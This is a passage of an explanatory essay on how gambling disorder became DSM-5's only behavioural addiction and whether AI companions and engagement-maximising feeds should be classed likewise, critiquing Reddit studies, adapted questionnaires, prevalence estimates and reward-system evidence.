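# Gambling disorder as the only behavioural addiction in DSM-5, and whether AI companions and feeds should be classed as addictive harms

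## How gambling came to be classed as an addiction

Gambling disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis for people who have lost control of their gambling and whose gambling causes serious distress or damages their work, finances or family life. Roughly 1 percent of the world's population meets the criteria, and another 1 to 4 percent have gambling problems that fall short of the diagnosis, according to *Clinical and Research Implications of Gambling Disorder in DSM-5* (Weinstock and Rash, 2014). The American Psychiatric Association first listed the condition in its diagnostic manual in 1980, as pathological gambling, among the disorders of impulse control. In 2013 it moved the condition into the chapter on alcohol and other drugs, making it the manual's first behavioural addiction, meaning an addiction to an activity rather than a drug. It was still the only one when Brand, Antons and colleagues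 (2024) reviewed the field.

The move matters beyond gambling because it removed the simplest reason for refusing to call an activity addictive, which was that the person takes no substance. AI companions and engagement-maximising feeds now raise the same issue. An AI companion is a chatbot that a company offers, or a person uses, for a continuing personal relationship, such as a friendship or romance. An engagement-maximising feed is a stream of posts or videos that an algorithm selects to increase how long a user spends on it or how much they interact with it. Whether either belongs in the same category as gambling depends a good deal on what persuaded psychiatrists to class gambling as an addiction, and on how strong that case was.

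### What a diagnosis decides

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), first published in 1952, is the American Psychiatric Association's catalogue of mental disorders and the criteria for diagnosing them. American clinicians use it to make diagnoses, insurers use it to decide what to pay for, and researchers use it to choose whom to study. The fifth edition, DSM-5, appeared in 2013, and a revision of its text followed in 2022. The other main system is the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which also covers physical illness and is now in its eleventh revision, ICD-11. British doctors have mostly used the ICD, but those who treat gamblers adopted the DSM criteria.

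According to *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, a 2026 review, where a manual places a disorder affects whether clinicians recognise it, whether insurers reimburse treatment, what researchers study and what drug companies develop. Before gambling was classed as an addiction, its placement limited research funding. Nancy Petry (2006), in *Should the scope of addictive behaviors be broadened to include pathological gambling?*, pointed out that the two American federal institutes for drug and alcohol research would pay for a gambling study only if the gamblers also had a drug or alcohol problem.

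A diagnosis establishes that a person has a recognisable cluster of symptoms and that these cause significant distress or impairment. It does not establish what brought the symptoms on. It is also narrower than the everyday meaning of "addiction". People call themselves addicted to sugar, exercise or their phones, and *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* describes this popular use of the term as sometimes overuse, since anything rewarding can lead people to do more of it than is reasonable.

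Weinstock and Rash stress that the changes in DSM-5 rested on research but came about through votes in expert committees and rulings from an oversight committee, and they call the result a product of compromise. The classification of gambling as an addiction is therefore a judgement by a group of specialists on incomplete evidence, not a measurement. This doesn't make it arbitrary, but one can ask how good the evidence was.

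### Four versions of the diagnosis

Pathological gambling first appeared in DSM-III, in 1980, as a disorder of impulse control. In these disorders, a person fails to resist an urge to do something harmful, feels rising tension before the act and pleasure or release during it, and feels guilt or regret afterwards. To diagnose pathological gambling, a clinician had to find a chronic and progressive inability to resist the urge to gamble, plus at least three of seven further signs. Five of these concerned money: arrests for fraud or theft, unpaid debts, loans from illegal lenders, money the person could not account for, and bailouts by other people. The other two were family trouble and absence from work.

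Petry knew of no study that had tested these criteria on gamblers. They seem to have come from clinical impressions, at a time when almost all the gamblers clinicians evaluated were men betting illegally. The accompanying description reads like a character sketch of such men, as "overconfident, somewhat abrasive, very energetic" and free with their money.

The revised third edition, DSM-III-R (1987), introduced the idea of addiction. It dropped the requirement that a person be unable to resist gambling and instead required any four of nine signs, most of which resembled the manual's criteria for drug dependence. These included tolerance (needing larger or more frequent bets to get the same excitement), withdrawal (restlessness or irritability when unable to gamble), gambling more than intended, and repeated failed attempts to stop. Only chasing, or returning to gamble to win back losses,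 had no counterpart among the drug criteria. Gambling was therefore described much like an addiction 26 years before the disorder changed chapters.

If a committee models the criteria for gambling on those for drug dependence, clinicians who apply them will tend to find gamblers who resemble drug users. Petry raised a version of this worry herself. A person with bad family relationships may report that both drinking and gambling harm the family, and the two disorders will then seem to occur together partly because the questions are similar. The resemblance may still be real, since gamblers could have denied having tolerance or withdrawal, and many report both. But similar symptoms are weaker support for the 2013 reclassification than they first appear. Results from any questionnaire about chatbots or feeds that a researcher has adapted from a gambling scale have the same weakness.

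DSM-IV, published in 1994, required five of ten signs. It added gambling to escape problems or low mood, and lying to conceal the extent of the gambling. It also brought back two signs involving money, illegal acts and reliance on others for bailouts, which were close to those of 1980. Five of the seven criteria for drug dependence still had nearly identical counterparts on the gambling list. The number of signs required had now risen from three to four to five, and Petry suspected that pathological gambling had become harder to be diagnosed with than drug dependence.

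DSM-5 brought the number of criteria required for diagnosis down again, to four of nine within 12 months. It also changed the name to gambling disorder because "pathological" was considered pejorative and redundant. The committee dropped the criterion on illegal acts because it added little. Weinstock and Rash cite a large community sample in which over 60 percent of people who met eight to ten criteria had committed such acts, against 0.4 percent of those who met one or two. Fewer than 3 percent of diagnosed gamblers would have lost the diagnosis through the deletion alone. Crime to finance gambling was thus characteristic of the most severe cases but did little to identify the rest. The manual's text still mentions it under the criterion on lying.

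In plain words, the nine current criteria are that the person:

1. needs to gamble with more and more money to get the same excitement;
2. is restless or irritable when trying to cut down or stop;
3. has tried repeatedly to control, reduce or stop gambling, and failed;
4. is often preoccupied with gambling, for example reliving past bets, planning the next one or thinking of ways to get the money;
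5. often gambles when distressed, for instance when anxious, guilty or depressed;
6. often returns another day, after losing, to get even;
7. lies to hide how much he or she gambles;
8. has put at risk or lost an important relationship, job, or educational or career opportunity because of gambling;
9. relies on others for money to relieve a desperate financial situation that gambling caused.

The gambling must also cause significant impairment or distress, and must not be better explained by a manic episode. The disorder is mild if a person meets four or five criteria, moderate if they meet six or seven, and severe if they meet eight or nine. DSM-5 no longer describes the disorder as necessarily chronic. Weinstock and Rash cite studies in which about a third of people who had ever had the disorder had not met the criteria in the past year, and few of them had sought professional help.

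Several studies found that the new threshold of four criteria classified people most accurately, but they counted people as true cases if they had sought treatment, which people seek or avoid for many reasons. The threshold for drug disorders is also much lower, at two criteria out of eleven. Weinstock and Rash show that someone who has lost control, is preoccupied and has suffered social consequences would be diagnosed with mild substance use disorder if the habit were a drug, but would get no diagnosis if it were gambling. The committee considered a threshold below four but rejected it because prevalence would have risen steeply with no sign of better diagnosis. There was also concern that a low threshold for the first addiction without a drug might have become the standard for every later candidate.

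### The work group and its reasons

The Association convened the committee responsible, the work group on substance-related disorders, in 2007. It had twelve members, most of them specialists in alcohol and drugs, and was led by the addiction psychiatrist Charles O'Brien. Petry was the only member whose listed speciality included gambling. The group could not run definitive new studies and worked from published papers and existing data. A subcommittee read the literature on gaming, shopping and other activities that people had proposed as addictions. The task force in charge of the whole manual asked the work group to move gambling, and the work group agreed. Most of the public comments on the gambling proposals favoured the move.

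The group gave five reasons. Gambling and drug problems often occur in the same people, have some similar symptoms, involve similar biological dysfunction, share some genetic liability, and respond to similar treatments.

Some of the arguments for classing gambling as an addiction are weaker than others. In the survey data that Petry reviewed in 2006, over 70 percent of pathological gamblers had an alcohol disorder and over 30 percent a drug disorder, but they also had high rates of mood, anxiety and personality disorders. She concluded that this overlap neither supported nor refuted classing gambling with substance disorders. She was similarly unconvinced by the similarities in treatment. Clinicians had borrowed twelve-step programmes and cognitive behavioural therapy from drug treatment, but therapists use many of the same methods for other psychiatric conditions, and one therapy for gamblers,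 aimed at their irrational beliefs about gambling, had no parallel in drug treatment. The biological findings then available seemed to her largely speculative. Her review ended with advantages and disadvantages on both sides and no verdict.

By 2013 O'Brien was much more confident. In Psychiatric News' *Gambling Disorder to Be Included in Addictions Chapter* (2013), he said that "addiction is a disorder of the brain reward system" and that it does not matter whether gambling, alcohol or another substance repeatedly activates that system. Psychiatrists still dispute this claim about mechanism, which has broader implications than a list of shared symptoms. If it is right, the chapter could in principle include any activity that acts on the reward system in the same way.

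Staff in drug clinics were already more likely than other mental health staff to ask patients about gambling, and Weinstock and Rash also expected the shared chapter to make such screening routine. That is a reason to want gambling in that chapter, but it isn't evidence that gambling is an addiction. The two are easy to confuse when someone proposes a new diagnosis because it would draw attention or money to a neglected problem.

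The word "addiction" was itself contentious. A majority of the work group had approved a chapter title without it, but the Association's Board of Trustees chose "Substance-Related and Addictive Disorders" instead.

### What stayed out

Apart from gambling, the work group examined gaming, general internet use, shopping, work and exercise. Of these, only gaming got any place in the manual. *An international consensus for assessing internet gaming disorder using the new DSM-5 approach* (Petry, Rehbein and colleagues, 2014), which four members of the work group co-wrote, explains that the group had found more than 250 publications on gaming. Some reported seizures and deaths after sessions lasting days without adequate food or sleep. But the group had found no agreement on how to diagnose the problem. Some researchers used drug criteria and others used gambling criteria, and estimates of prevalence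 ran from under 1 percent to about 10 percent depending on the choice.

The group therefore put internet gaming disorder in Section III, the part of DSM-5 for conditions that need more research before the Association might accept them as formal disorders. The American Psychiatric Association's fact sheet *Internet Gaming Disorder* (2013) states that the criteria do not cover general use of the internet or social media. According to Petry and colleagues, few studies had compared different online activities, and those few found that gaming differed in its prevalence, the kind of people affected and the risk of harm. They also warn against using the gaming criteria for other activities until researchers have separately established their reliability, validity and thresholds. This warning would apply to a questionnaire that simply replaced "game" with "chatbot" or "feed".

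Withdrawal also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers distress that arises when a player cannot start a game or is deliberately trying to stop, but not a child's outburst when a parent cuts the connection mid-game.

The other candidates were not classed as addictions, mostly because there was too little research on them. In *DSM-5 and the Decision Not to Include Sex, Shopping or Stealing*, Piquet-Pessôa, Ferreira and colleagues (2014) reviewed three of them and agreed with the decision in each case. Compulsive buyers describe overpowering urges and a "high" from the purchase, but the researchers found only one functional brain imaging study of them. They also found one imaging study of compulsive sexual behaviour, of a different type. Kleptomania, the urge to steal worthless things, resembles an addiction in some ways, including its response to drugs that block opioid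 receptors. But there were too few biological studies of it, and it stayed with the impulse-control disorders, the category gambling had just left.

According to *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions*, separate work groups dealt with sex and eating and found too little peer-reviewed evidence to call either an addiction. Live Science reported that the Association left hypersexual disorder out of the whole manual, including the section for further study. The group judged that the research on exercise and work was too limited, or that the behaviour was too unlike a drug disorder. Some of the caution was about credibility. Petry had noted in 2006 that researchers had already described addictions to television and chocolate, and she feared a catch-all category in which any excess became an illness.

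The work group's decision in 2013 to class only gambling as a behavioural addiction partly reflected how much research existed, since gambling had been studied for decades and shopping very little. The absence of social media from DSM-5 is therefore poor evidence that nobody can be addicted to a feed, and today's AI companions did not yet exist.

The World Health Organization's ICD-11 classes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder as disorders due to addictive behaviours, so gambling is the only behavioural addiction in DSM-5 but not in ICD-11. *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan* gives the definition of this class as recognisable and clinically significant syndromes, with distress or interference in personal functioning, that arise from repeated rewarding behaviour other than the use of dependence-producing substances. Both disorders can occur online or offline.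 While ICD-11 was in draft, Saunders (2017) observed in *Substance use and addictive disorders in DSM 5 and ICD 10* that specialists were coming to accept both conditions as addictive. Neither system lists a social media disorder, but Brand and colleagues treat "problematic use" of social media as a possible addition. The term describes use that causes trouble, whether or not it is a disorder.

### A disorder, a design and a law

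Someone who says that AI companions or feeds are addictive "like gambling" may mean any of three things, and gambling shows how much those meanings can differ.

Calling AI companions or feeds addictive may mean that some users have a disorder. The evidence for that claim is clinical and covers users' symptoms, how badly their lives suffer, and whether the trouble lasts. All nine criteria for gambling disorder describe the gambler rather than the game, so a diagnosis doesn't show whether a slot machine is more dangerous than a lottery ticket.

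The claim may instead be that the product's design causes harm. Design can hurt people who have no disorder. Weinstock and Rash report large debts and suicidal thoughts among gamblers below the diagnostic threshold, who outnumber diagnosed gamblers. A disorder can also exist without a design to blame, since people with kleptomania steal from ordinary shops. Counting symptoms among a product's users therefore can't show that its design is at fault. That requires comparing the design with another one, or with going without the product.

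Finally, the claim may be that the law should treat the product as it treats gambling, with rules such as age limits, design limits, warnings, levies, or self-exclusion schemes through which people bar themselves from playing. Legal restrictions and diagnoses have developed separately. The men whose habits shaped the 1980 criteria were mostly betting illegally, so the prohibitions predated any diagnosis. By contrast, DSM-5 includes a diagnosis of caffeine withdrawal, but shops can sell coffee to anyone.

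## What people report in interviews, questionnaires and forum posts

Clinicians diagnose gambling disorder largely from what gamblers tell them, and almost all research on chatbot addiction so far relies on users' online posts or questionnaire answers. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody else can observe a craving or a secret plan to raise money for the next bet. But the answers depend on whom researchers ask and how they word the questions, and both are serious problems in the chatbot research.

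### Gamblers' symptoms

Petry compiled the symptoms of pathological gamblers from two US national surveys. One had found 63 and the other 187 among more than 43,000 respondents. Both surveys used the criteria of DSM-IV, the edition then in force.

| Symptom | Survey with 63 gamblers | Survey with 187 gamblers |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | 87% | 98% |
| Chasing losses | 84% | 90% |
| Lying about gambling | 78% | 81% |
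| Gambling to escape | 84% | 67% |
| Tolerance | 57% | 79% |
| Failed attempts to stop | 65% | 67% |
| Withdrawal | 71% | 48% |
| Relying on bailouts | 54% | 50% |
| Risked relationships | 62% | 37% |
| Illegal acts | 19% | 18% |

The percentages are high partly because everyone in the table had met at least five of the ten criteria, so each column had to average at least 50 percent. The order of the symptoms is more informative. Across the surveys, the five most common were preoccupation, chasing, lying, escape and tolerance. Petry points out that only preoccupation and tolerance had a direct counterpart in the criteria for drug dependence. Gamblers' most common complaints therefore partly resembled those of drug users and partly those of people who keep losing money.

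The surveys differ by more than 20 percentage points on both tolerance and withdrawal, the two symptoms that most resemble drug dependence. One found withdrawal more common than tolerance, and the other found the reverse. Petry suggests that such differences may come from the wording of the questions, the samples, or the use of telephone rather than face-to-face interviews. If so, reports of these two symptoms are the most sensitive to how the interviewer asks about them.

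Petry also describes better evidence for the diagnosis, an analysis of 399 people who had at least one symptom. Most of those with only one or two had chased losses. People with three or four typically also reported lying, escape and preoccupation. Loss of control, withdrawal, damaged relationships and bailouts became common only among those who met the threshold for diagnosis. The symptoms seem to build up in a rough order, as expected if they measure the severity of a single problem. This also means that chasing, the symptom most specific to gambling, is common in people who don't have the disorder.

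The high rates of alcohol and drug disorders among gamblers also come from the survey of 43,000 people. Petry thought these rates did not show how gambling should be classified, because psychiatric conditions often occur together. Being young, being male and having a low income raise the risk of both gambling and drug problems, but they are also related to many other conditions.

Kotyuk, Magi and colleagues later found a similar pattern in Hungary, where they surveyed 3,003 students with an average age of 21 (*Co-occurrences of substance use and other potentially addictive behaviors*, 2020). Gambling was associated with smoking, drinking and cannabis use. But smoking and drinking were also associated with eating disorders, and smoking with heavy exercise. They interpret these overlaps as support for a common basis to all these behaviours. One can equally conclude that overlap with substance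 use is too easy a test for classing a behaviour as an addiction, since eating disorders would pass it too.

### Six components of addiction

Researchers who study chatbots and feeds mostly take their list of symptoms from Mark Griffiths, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University. In 2005 he argued that all addictions, with or without a drug, share six components:

- salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour;
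- mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel;
- tolerance: they need more of it to get the same effect;
- withdrawal: they feel bad when they cannot do it;
- conflict: it interferes with work, relationships or other activities;
- relapse: they try to cut down and fail.

Each component on Griffiths's list has a close match among the DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder. The list leaves out chasing losses, lying and bailouts, so it can fit activities that don't involve betting. But some components also fit harmless enthusiasms. A keen amateur violinist may think about music all day, play to cheer herself up, practise for longer each year and be miserable when a sprained wrist stops her playing. Without conflict or relapse, there is little reason to think anything is wrong with her.

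### Chatbot users on Reddit

The most detailed account of what self-described chatbot addicts experience comes from Reddit posts analysed in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The researchers searched for forums where people discussed AI alongside words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". They used software to rank posts by how closely their meaning matched the search terms, screened the results by hand and added the most popular comments. This gave them 794 posts and comments from 14 forums, written between the release of ChatGPT and April 2025.

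Three coders with backgrounds in computer science then labelled the entries. At first they disagreed mostly about posts that discussed chatbot addiction in general, so they kept only accounts of the writer's own problem. That left 334 entries and raised the coders' agreement from 0.69 to 0.78, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Of the 334 entries, 197 described at least one symptom. Among these, salience appeared in 55 percent, conflict in 32 percent, relapse in 23 percent, withdrawal in 19 percent and mood modification in 14 percent. Coders also found trouble managing emotions in 24 percent and mental changes, such as brain fog or a decline in writing ability, in 12 percent. One user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and felt physical pain in the chest when doing anything else. Two others dreamt of using a chatbot while trying to cut down, much as former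 drug users dream of taking drugs.

These percentages aren't comparable with the gamblers' higher ones, because interviewers asked the gamblers about every symptom, whereas people on Reddit mentioned only what they chose to. Someone with a lot of withdrawal symptoms may not have mentioned them in a post.

Shen and colleagues sorted the entries into three types of addiction. The largest, Escapist Roleplay, had 125 entries and involves users becoming absorbed in stories and characters they create with the chatbot. Some of these users already struggled with maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasy so extensive that it disrupts daily life. Another 86 entries fell under Pseudosocial Companion, in which users treat the chatbot as a friend, relative or lover, often out of loneliness. Only 13 fell under Epistemic Rabbit Hole, the compulsive asking of one question after another. The type of the remaining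 entries was unclear. Shen and colleagues attribute all three types to how easily a chatbot gives users exactly what they ask for.

The size of the roleplay group matters for the debate about AI companions because many of the people who called themselves addicted were more like compulsive fiction writers than the popular image of a lonely person in love with a chatbot.

The type also seemed to affect what helped people stop. In 79 entries the writers rated something they had tried. Thirteen called simply cutting down or deleting the app helpful, and 15 called it unhelpful. Among roleplayers, 18 of 19 entries about hobbies or substitutes such as writing, drawing and gaming were favourable. Spending time with real people helped all four of the companion users who mentioned it and none of the three roleplayers. The numbers are tiny, but the pattern makes sense if people were using chatbots to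 meet different needs.

A more basic limitation is that the search terms selected people who already thought they were addicted, or feared they were. In *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the University of British Columbia's announcement of the study, senior author Dongwook Yoon calls AI addiction "a growing problem causing many harms" and complains that some researchers deny that it is real. The posts are evidence against outright denial, because people report neglected schoolwork, lost interests and repeated failures to quit, and there is no obvious reason for so many of them to invent this. But the posts weren't drawn from a known number of users, so they can't show whether the problem is growing, or whether it affects one user in ten or one in ten thousand.

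Shen and colleagues also present the match between the posts and Griffiths's components as evidence that chatbot addiction is a behavioural addiction. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coders took several of their symptom categories from Griffiths. The posts could still have failed to match, though, and for tolerance they did. Shen and colleagues did not find the usual pattern of people needing more and more time to get the same effect. Instead, users tended to open more conversations and bring the chatbot into more parts of their lives. Shen and colleagues suggest that this may be a different form of tolerance, but anyone who finds a tool useful will tend to use it for more things, so the pattern doesn't distinguish tolerance from ordinary satisfied use.

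### A language model as the reader

A second study of Reddit used a language model to cover far more posts. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected 248,830 posts from seven forums about AI companions, over 60 percent of them from the forum for the companion app Replika. The model, Llama 3.3, picked out 8,207 passages in which someone described an exchange with a companion. It then labelled the role the companion played, such as friend, romantic partner or coach, and any of six signs of addiction adapted from Griffiths.

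Mood modification was the most common sign, appearing for instance in 38 percent of the passages about romantic partners. Disruption of daily life was most common with companions acting as coaches, at 25 percent, followed by guardians at 19 percent and friends at 17 percent. It may have been more common with coaches than with romantic partners because people turn to a coach when their lives are already in disorder, and then write about both in the same post.

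Agarwal and colleagues apply the labels of addiction loosely. In one passage, a user sends an AI companion a picture of a burrito and ends up blushing and distracted at work, which they count as both mood modification and salience. A flirtatious message from a human partner could have the same effect, and few people would call it a symptom. They also rename tolerance "attachment to chatbot" and define it as use that escalates over time, but a person can be attached to a companion, or to a spouse, without needing more and more contact.

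Human annotators checked 40 passages and found the model's addiction labels 80 percent accurate. That is respectable for such a vague task, but errors in a fifth of cases could distort the figures for the rarer signs. The percentages refer to passages rather than people, so one prolific writer can be counted many times. For the very large Character.AI forum, the sample included only popular posts, which probably favoured dramatic stories. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they inferred the signs from users' narratives and diagnosed nobody.

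Withdrawal is especially hard to recognise in a post. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, describes a study of a Replika forum after the company removed erotic roleplay from the app. Users wrote of grief, anger and loss. Vasiliu likens these reactions to withdrawal, but they also resemble what people feel when a relationship ends. The gaming criteria exclude a child's outburst when someone else stops the game, and here too someone else had cut off the activity.

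### Questionnaires with the nouns changed

Questionnaires avoid some of these problems because every respondent answers the same questions, and researchers can give them to people who have never thought of themselves as addicted. Vasiliu counts at least seven for problematic use of generative AI. One of them, PUCAI-6, has six questions that closely follow Griffiths's list, covering preoccupation, loss of control, escape from bad moods, tolerance, withdrawal and conflict.

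Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and traced the studies' questions to scales for addiction to social media, smartphones, mobile apps and computers. One study of AI companions had taken seven questions from a scale for addiction to fast food. *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* adapted a scale about conversational AI by replacing that term with "generative AI", so that respondents rated statements such as "I felt an urge to use GAI more and more."

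Such scales produce surprisingly high rates. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17 percent were dependent on AI at the start and 24 percent a term later, and a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe in which 33 percent showed addictive patterns. By comparison, about 1 percent of people have gambling disorder. Either chatbots have produced an addiction many times more common than gambling disorder within a few years, or the scales measure something milder.

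A chatbot scale adapted from one for another addiction has the same weakness as gambling criteria modelled on those for drug dependence, since whoever chose the questions had already assumed that the two conditions were alike. People who use chatbots a lot will agree with several of the statements, so the answers will tend to correlate and the researcher can report that the scale is reliable. But this doesn't test whether heavy chatbot use is an addiction. Dagnino and colleagues make this objection to most of the scales they reviewed, and Vasiliu warns of a "conceptual tautology".

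In the largest of these studies, *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 19,484 pupils aged 7 to 17 in the Chinese city of Wenzhou, all of whom had used generative AI. They adapted a ten-question smartphone addiction scale by replacing the smartphone wording with AI wording and adjusting several questions to suit pupils' lives. The answers were highly consistent with one another, but the researchers dropped two questions that fitted poorly, one about using AI for longer than intended and the other about carrying on despite trouble with other people. Both describe familiar features of addiction. Their poor fit suggests that AI use may not follow the same pattern as smartphone use, though another method of analysis would have kept both questions.

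On the eight remaining questions, 38 percent of pupils had the lowest possible score. A statistical procedure that groups people with similar answers put 7.2 percent in a high-scoring class. Wang and colleagues derived a cut-off score that separates this class from the rest almost perfectly, but they acknowledge that this is to be expected because the class and the score come from the same eight answers. They warn against using the cut-off for diagnosis or screening. Without an independent judgement of which pupils were in trouble, the 7.2 percent is only the share of pupils who scored high.

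Other cut-offs are cruder. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* places everyone at or above the 75th percentile in its "high" band, so about a quarter of the researchers who supplied the original scores would fall there whatever their relationship with AI. The paper presents the scale as a tool for raising awareness, though, rather than for diagnosis.

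Some of the questions have little to do with addiction. Dagnino and colleagues single out the item "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", but someone who agrees with it may simply have found a good way to look things up. Another scale, used in five further studies, covers topics such as fear of becoming obsolete, which is a worry about AI rather than a compulsion to use it.

Scales borrowed from addiction research can also miss real problems. A user who has come to prefer a chatbot to human company may have no failed attempts to quit, because he has never wanted to, and no withdrawal, because the chatbot is always available. Dagnino and colleagues found eight studies of emotional dependence, five of which measured it with an addiction scale. Such scales may therefore overstate how many people have a problem while missing the preference for chatbots over people that most worries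 critics of AI companions.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, dispute the idea of ChatGPT addiction. They note that at least four scales already existed to measure it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that a behaviour should count as addictive only if there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, which they say was missing from the research on chatbots. They fear that a premature label would lead to needless treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

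Shen and colleagues offer their Reddit posts as an answer to this criticism, and the posts do include accounts of all four. These accounts show that the question deserves study, but the criticism still applies to the questionnaires, because the fact that some users are badly affected doesn't show that a given high scorer is one of them. Psychiatrists disagree more broadly about whether such findings could ever justify a new diagnosis.

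### The same problem with social media

Social media research is older and has much larger samples. According to the World Health Organization's European office, 11 percent of adolescents showed signs of problematic social media use in 2022, up from 7 percent in 2018. The figures come from a school survey in dozens of countries that uses a questionnaire called the Social Media Disorder Scale.

Maurage, Billieux and colleagues (2026), in *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior*, reanalysed an earlier round of this survey, with 190,335 pupils from 40 countries. (Billieux is also a critic of the concept of ChatGPT addiction.) They tested whether all the questions measure one thing, as researchers usually assume when they add the answers into a total score. In most regions, a model that separated salience and tolerance from the other symptoms fitted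 the answers slightly better. More importantly, the salience and tolerance questions had almost no relation to psychological problems, poor sleep or life satisfaction, while the remaining questions were weakly related to them.

A teenager can therefore gain points on the scale by thinking about social media a lot and wanting more of it, even if there is little sign that this does any harm. Maurage, Billieux and colleagues conclude that such scales may inflate prevalence. If the same is true for chatbots, it would affect much of the evidence, because salience was by far the most common symptom in the posts that Shen and colleagues studied. Preoccupation was also the most common symptom among gamblers, but in their case it came with lies, bailouts and damaged relationships.

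### Why rare conditions produce false alarms

Even a good questionnaire can mislead when the condition is rare. Take a purely hypothetical example, in which 1 percent of people have some disorder and a questionnaire for it has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder whom the test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Now give the questionnaire to 10,000 people:

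- 100 people have the disorder, and the test flags 90 of them;
- 9,900 people do not have it, and the test wrongly flags 5 percent of them, which is 495.

The test flags 585 people, of whom only 90, or 15 percent, have the disorder. A researcher who treated the share of people above the cut-off as the prevalence would report almost 6 percent, when the true figure is 1 percent. If 10 percent of people had the disorder, the same test would flag 1,350, of whom 900, or two thirds, would have it. A questionnaire can therefore work tolerably in a clinic, where many patients have the disorder, but badly in a school, where few students do.

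Estimates of how common pathological gambling is also vary widely. Petry reports a survey in which 4.0 percent of Americans were pathological gamblers according to an older questionnaire, the South Oaks Gambling Screen, but only 2.0 percent were according to questions that followed the DSM-IV criteria. Nine of the older questionnaire's 20 questions are about where people borrow money. Two other national surveys with DSM-IV questions found rates of 0.4 and 0.8 percent. If estimates for a well-studied disorder can vary this much, a rate of 17 or 33 percent for chatbot dependence deserves little confidence.

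Chatbot researchers cannot yet correct for false alarms because they don't know how many to expect. To calculate a scale's sensitivity and specificity, they need a separate way to find out who has the condition, such as a clinical interview, and there is no accepted diagnosis to apply. Gambling researchers have an advantage because a gambler's debts and convictions leave records that don't depend on his memory or honesty. Some harms that chatbot users describe, such as falling grades, would also leave records, but the scales record users' own opinions.

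### Which came first

People can report that they feel distressed, or that they tried to stop and failed, much more reliably than they can identify what caused the distress. In the Wenzhou survey, pupils with higher scores for problematic AI use had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and insomnia, and more signs of addiction to short videos. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of Danish high school students in which those who talked to chatbots as friends were lonelier and felt less supported than students who didn't use chatbots. A single survey can't show whether heavy use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turn to chatbots.

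Following the same people over time helps somewhat. The study of Chinese adolescents that found rates of 17 and 24 percent did this, and 3,843 of them answered again in the second round. According to Vasiliu, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence on AI did not predict later anxiety or depression. The link held for adolescents who used AI to escape bad feelings or for company, but not for those who used it for entertainment or to get things done. This is evidence against the simple explanation that chatbots make healthy teenagers ill. But the researchers measured dependence with five questions adapted from a smartphone scale, and they followed the adolescents for only one school term, which is a short time for harm to develop.

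Gambling to relieve distress is also one of the criteria for gambling disorder, so a problem that begins as an escape can still become a disorder of its own. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression but not addiction, who had ChatGPT play five virtual lovers, all modelled on his idol. He spent around two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two characters who resembled caring sisters and kept romance out of the conversations. He improved over the next ten days while still using the chatbot, which suggests that the romance did more harm than the time he spent chatting. But this is a single case with no comparison, so he might have improved anyway.

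## Brain scans, twin studies and drug treatment

Biological evidence appeals to people who distrust questionnaires because it doesn't depend on what gamblers say about themselves. Three of the work group's five reasons for moving gambling in 2013 were that it shares biology, genes and effective treatments with drug addiction. Research since then supports some of this, but gamblers have turned out to differ from drug users on dopamine, the brain chemical most often mentioned in arguments about addiction.

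### Food and sex activate the reward system too

O'Brien called addiction a disorder of the brain reward system, a set of brain regions that respond to rewards and to signs that a reward is coming. Nerve cells in this system communicate partly through dopamine. Addictive drugs raise dopamine levels in the striatum, an important part of the system deep in the brain. Winning money also activates the system, but that alone doesn't show that gambling is addictive for the same reason as cocaine.

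But ordinary pleasures also raise dopamine. Since the 1980s researchers have been able to measure dopamine in the brains of living rats with a fine probe. *Disordered gambling* (Clark, 2014), a review by a gambling researcher at the University of British Columbia, collected some of the results. Food raised dopamine by 37 percent, and mating roughly doubled it in male rats. Heroin raised it by 150 to 300 percent, and injected stimulants raised it at least fivefold.

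Drugs therefore had the larger effect, but a larger rise in dopamine doesn't necessarily make a reward more attractive. Most rats given a choice between a lever for cocaine and one for sugar choose sugar, even after long experience of cocaine, and only about 10 percent reliably choose the drug. Recordings from single cells in the striatum also suggest a smaller gap. Among cells that responded to signals for both rewards, the response to cocaine signals was only about 50 percent stronger. Clark concludes that drugs are more potent than natural rewards but not different in kind.

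Showing that an activity "activates the reward system" doesn't show that it is addictive, because eating dinner also releases dopamine and isn't addictive. Requiring a release as large as a drug causes might exclude gambling, since gamblers take nothing that forces their dopamine up. Clark suggests that gambling needs an added ingredient to make up for the missing drug, such as uncertainty about the outcome or players' mistaken beliefs about chance. A better test is whether people with gambling disorder differ from other people in the same ways that drug users do.

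### What scans of gamblers show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes where nerve cells are working harder. It shows which brain regions respond to a picture or a win, but measures dopamine only indirectly. Positron emission tomography (PET) can be more specific. Researchers inject a weakly radioactive tracer that attaches to a chosen target, such as the D2 receptor, a molecule cells use to detect dopamine. The signal's strength indicates how many of these receptors are available.

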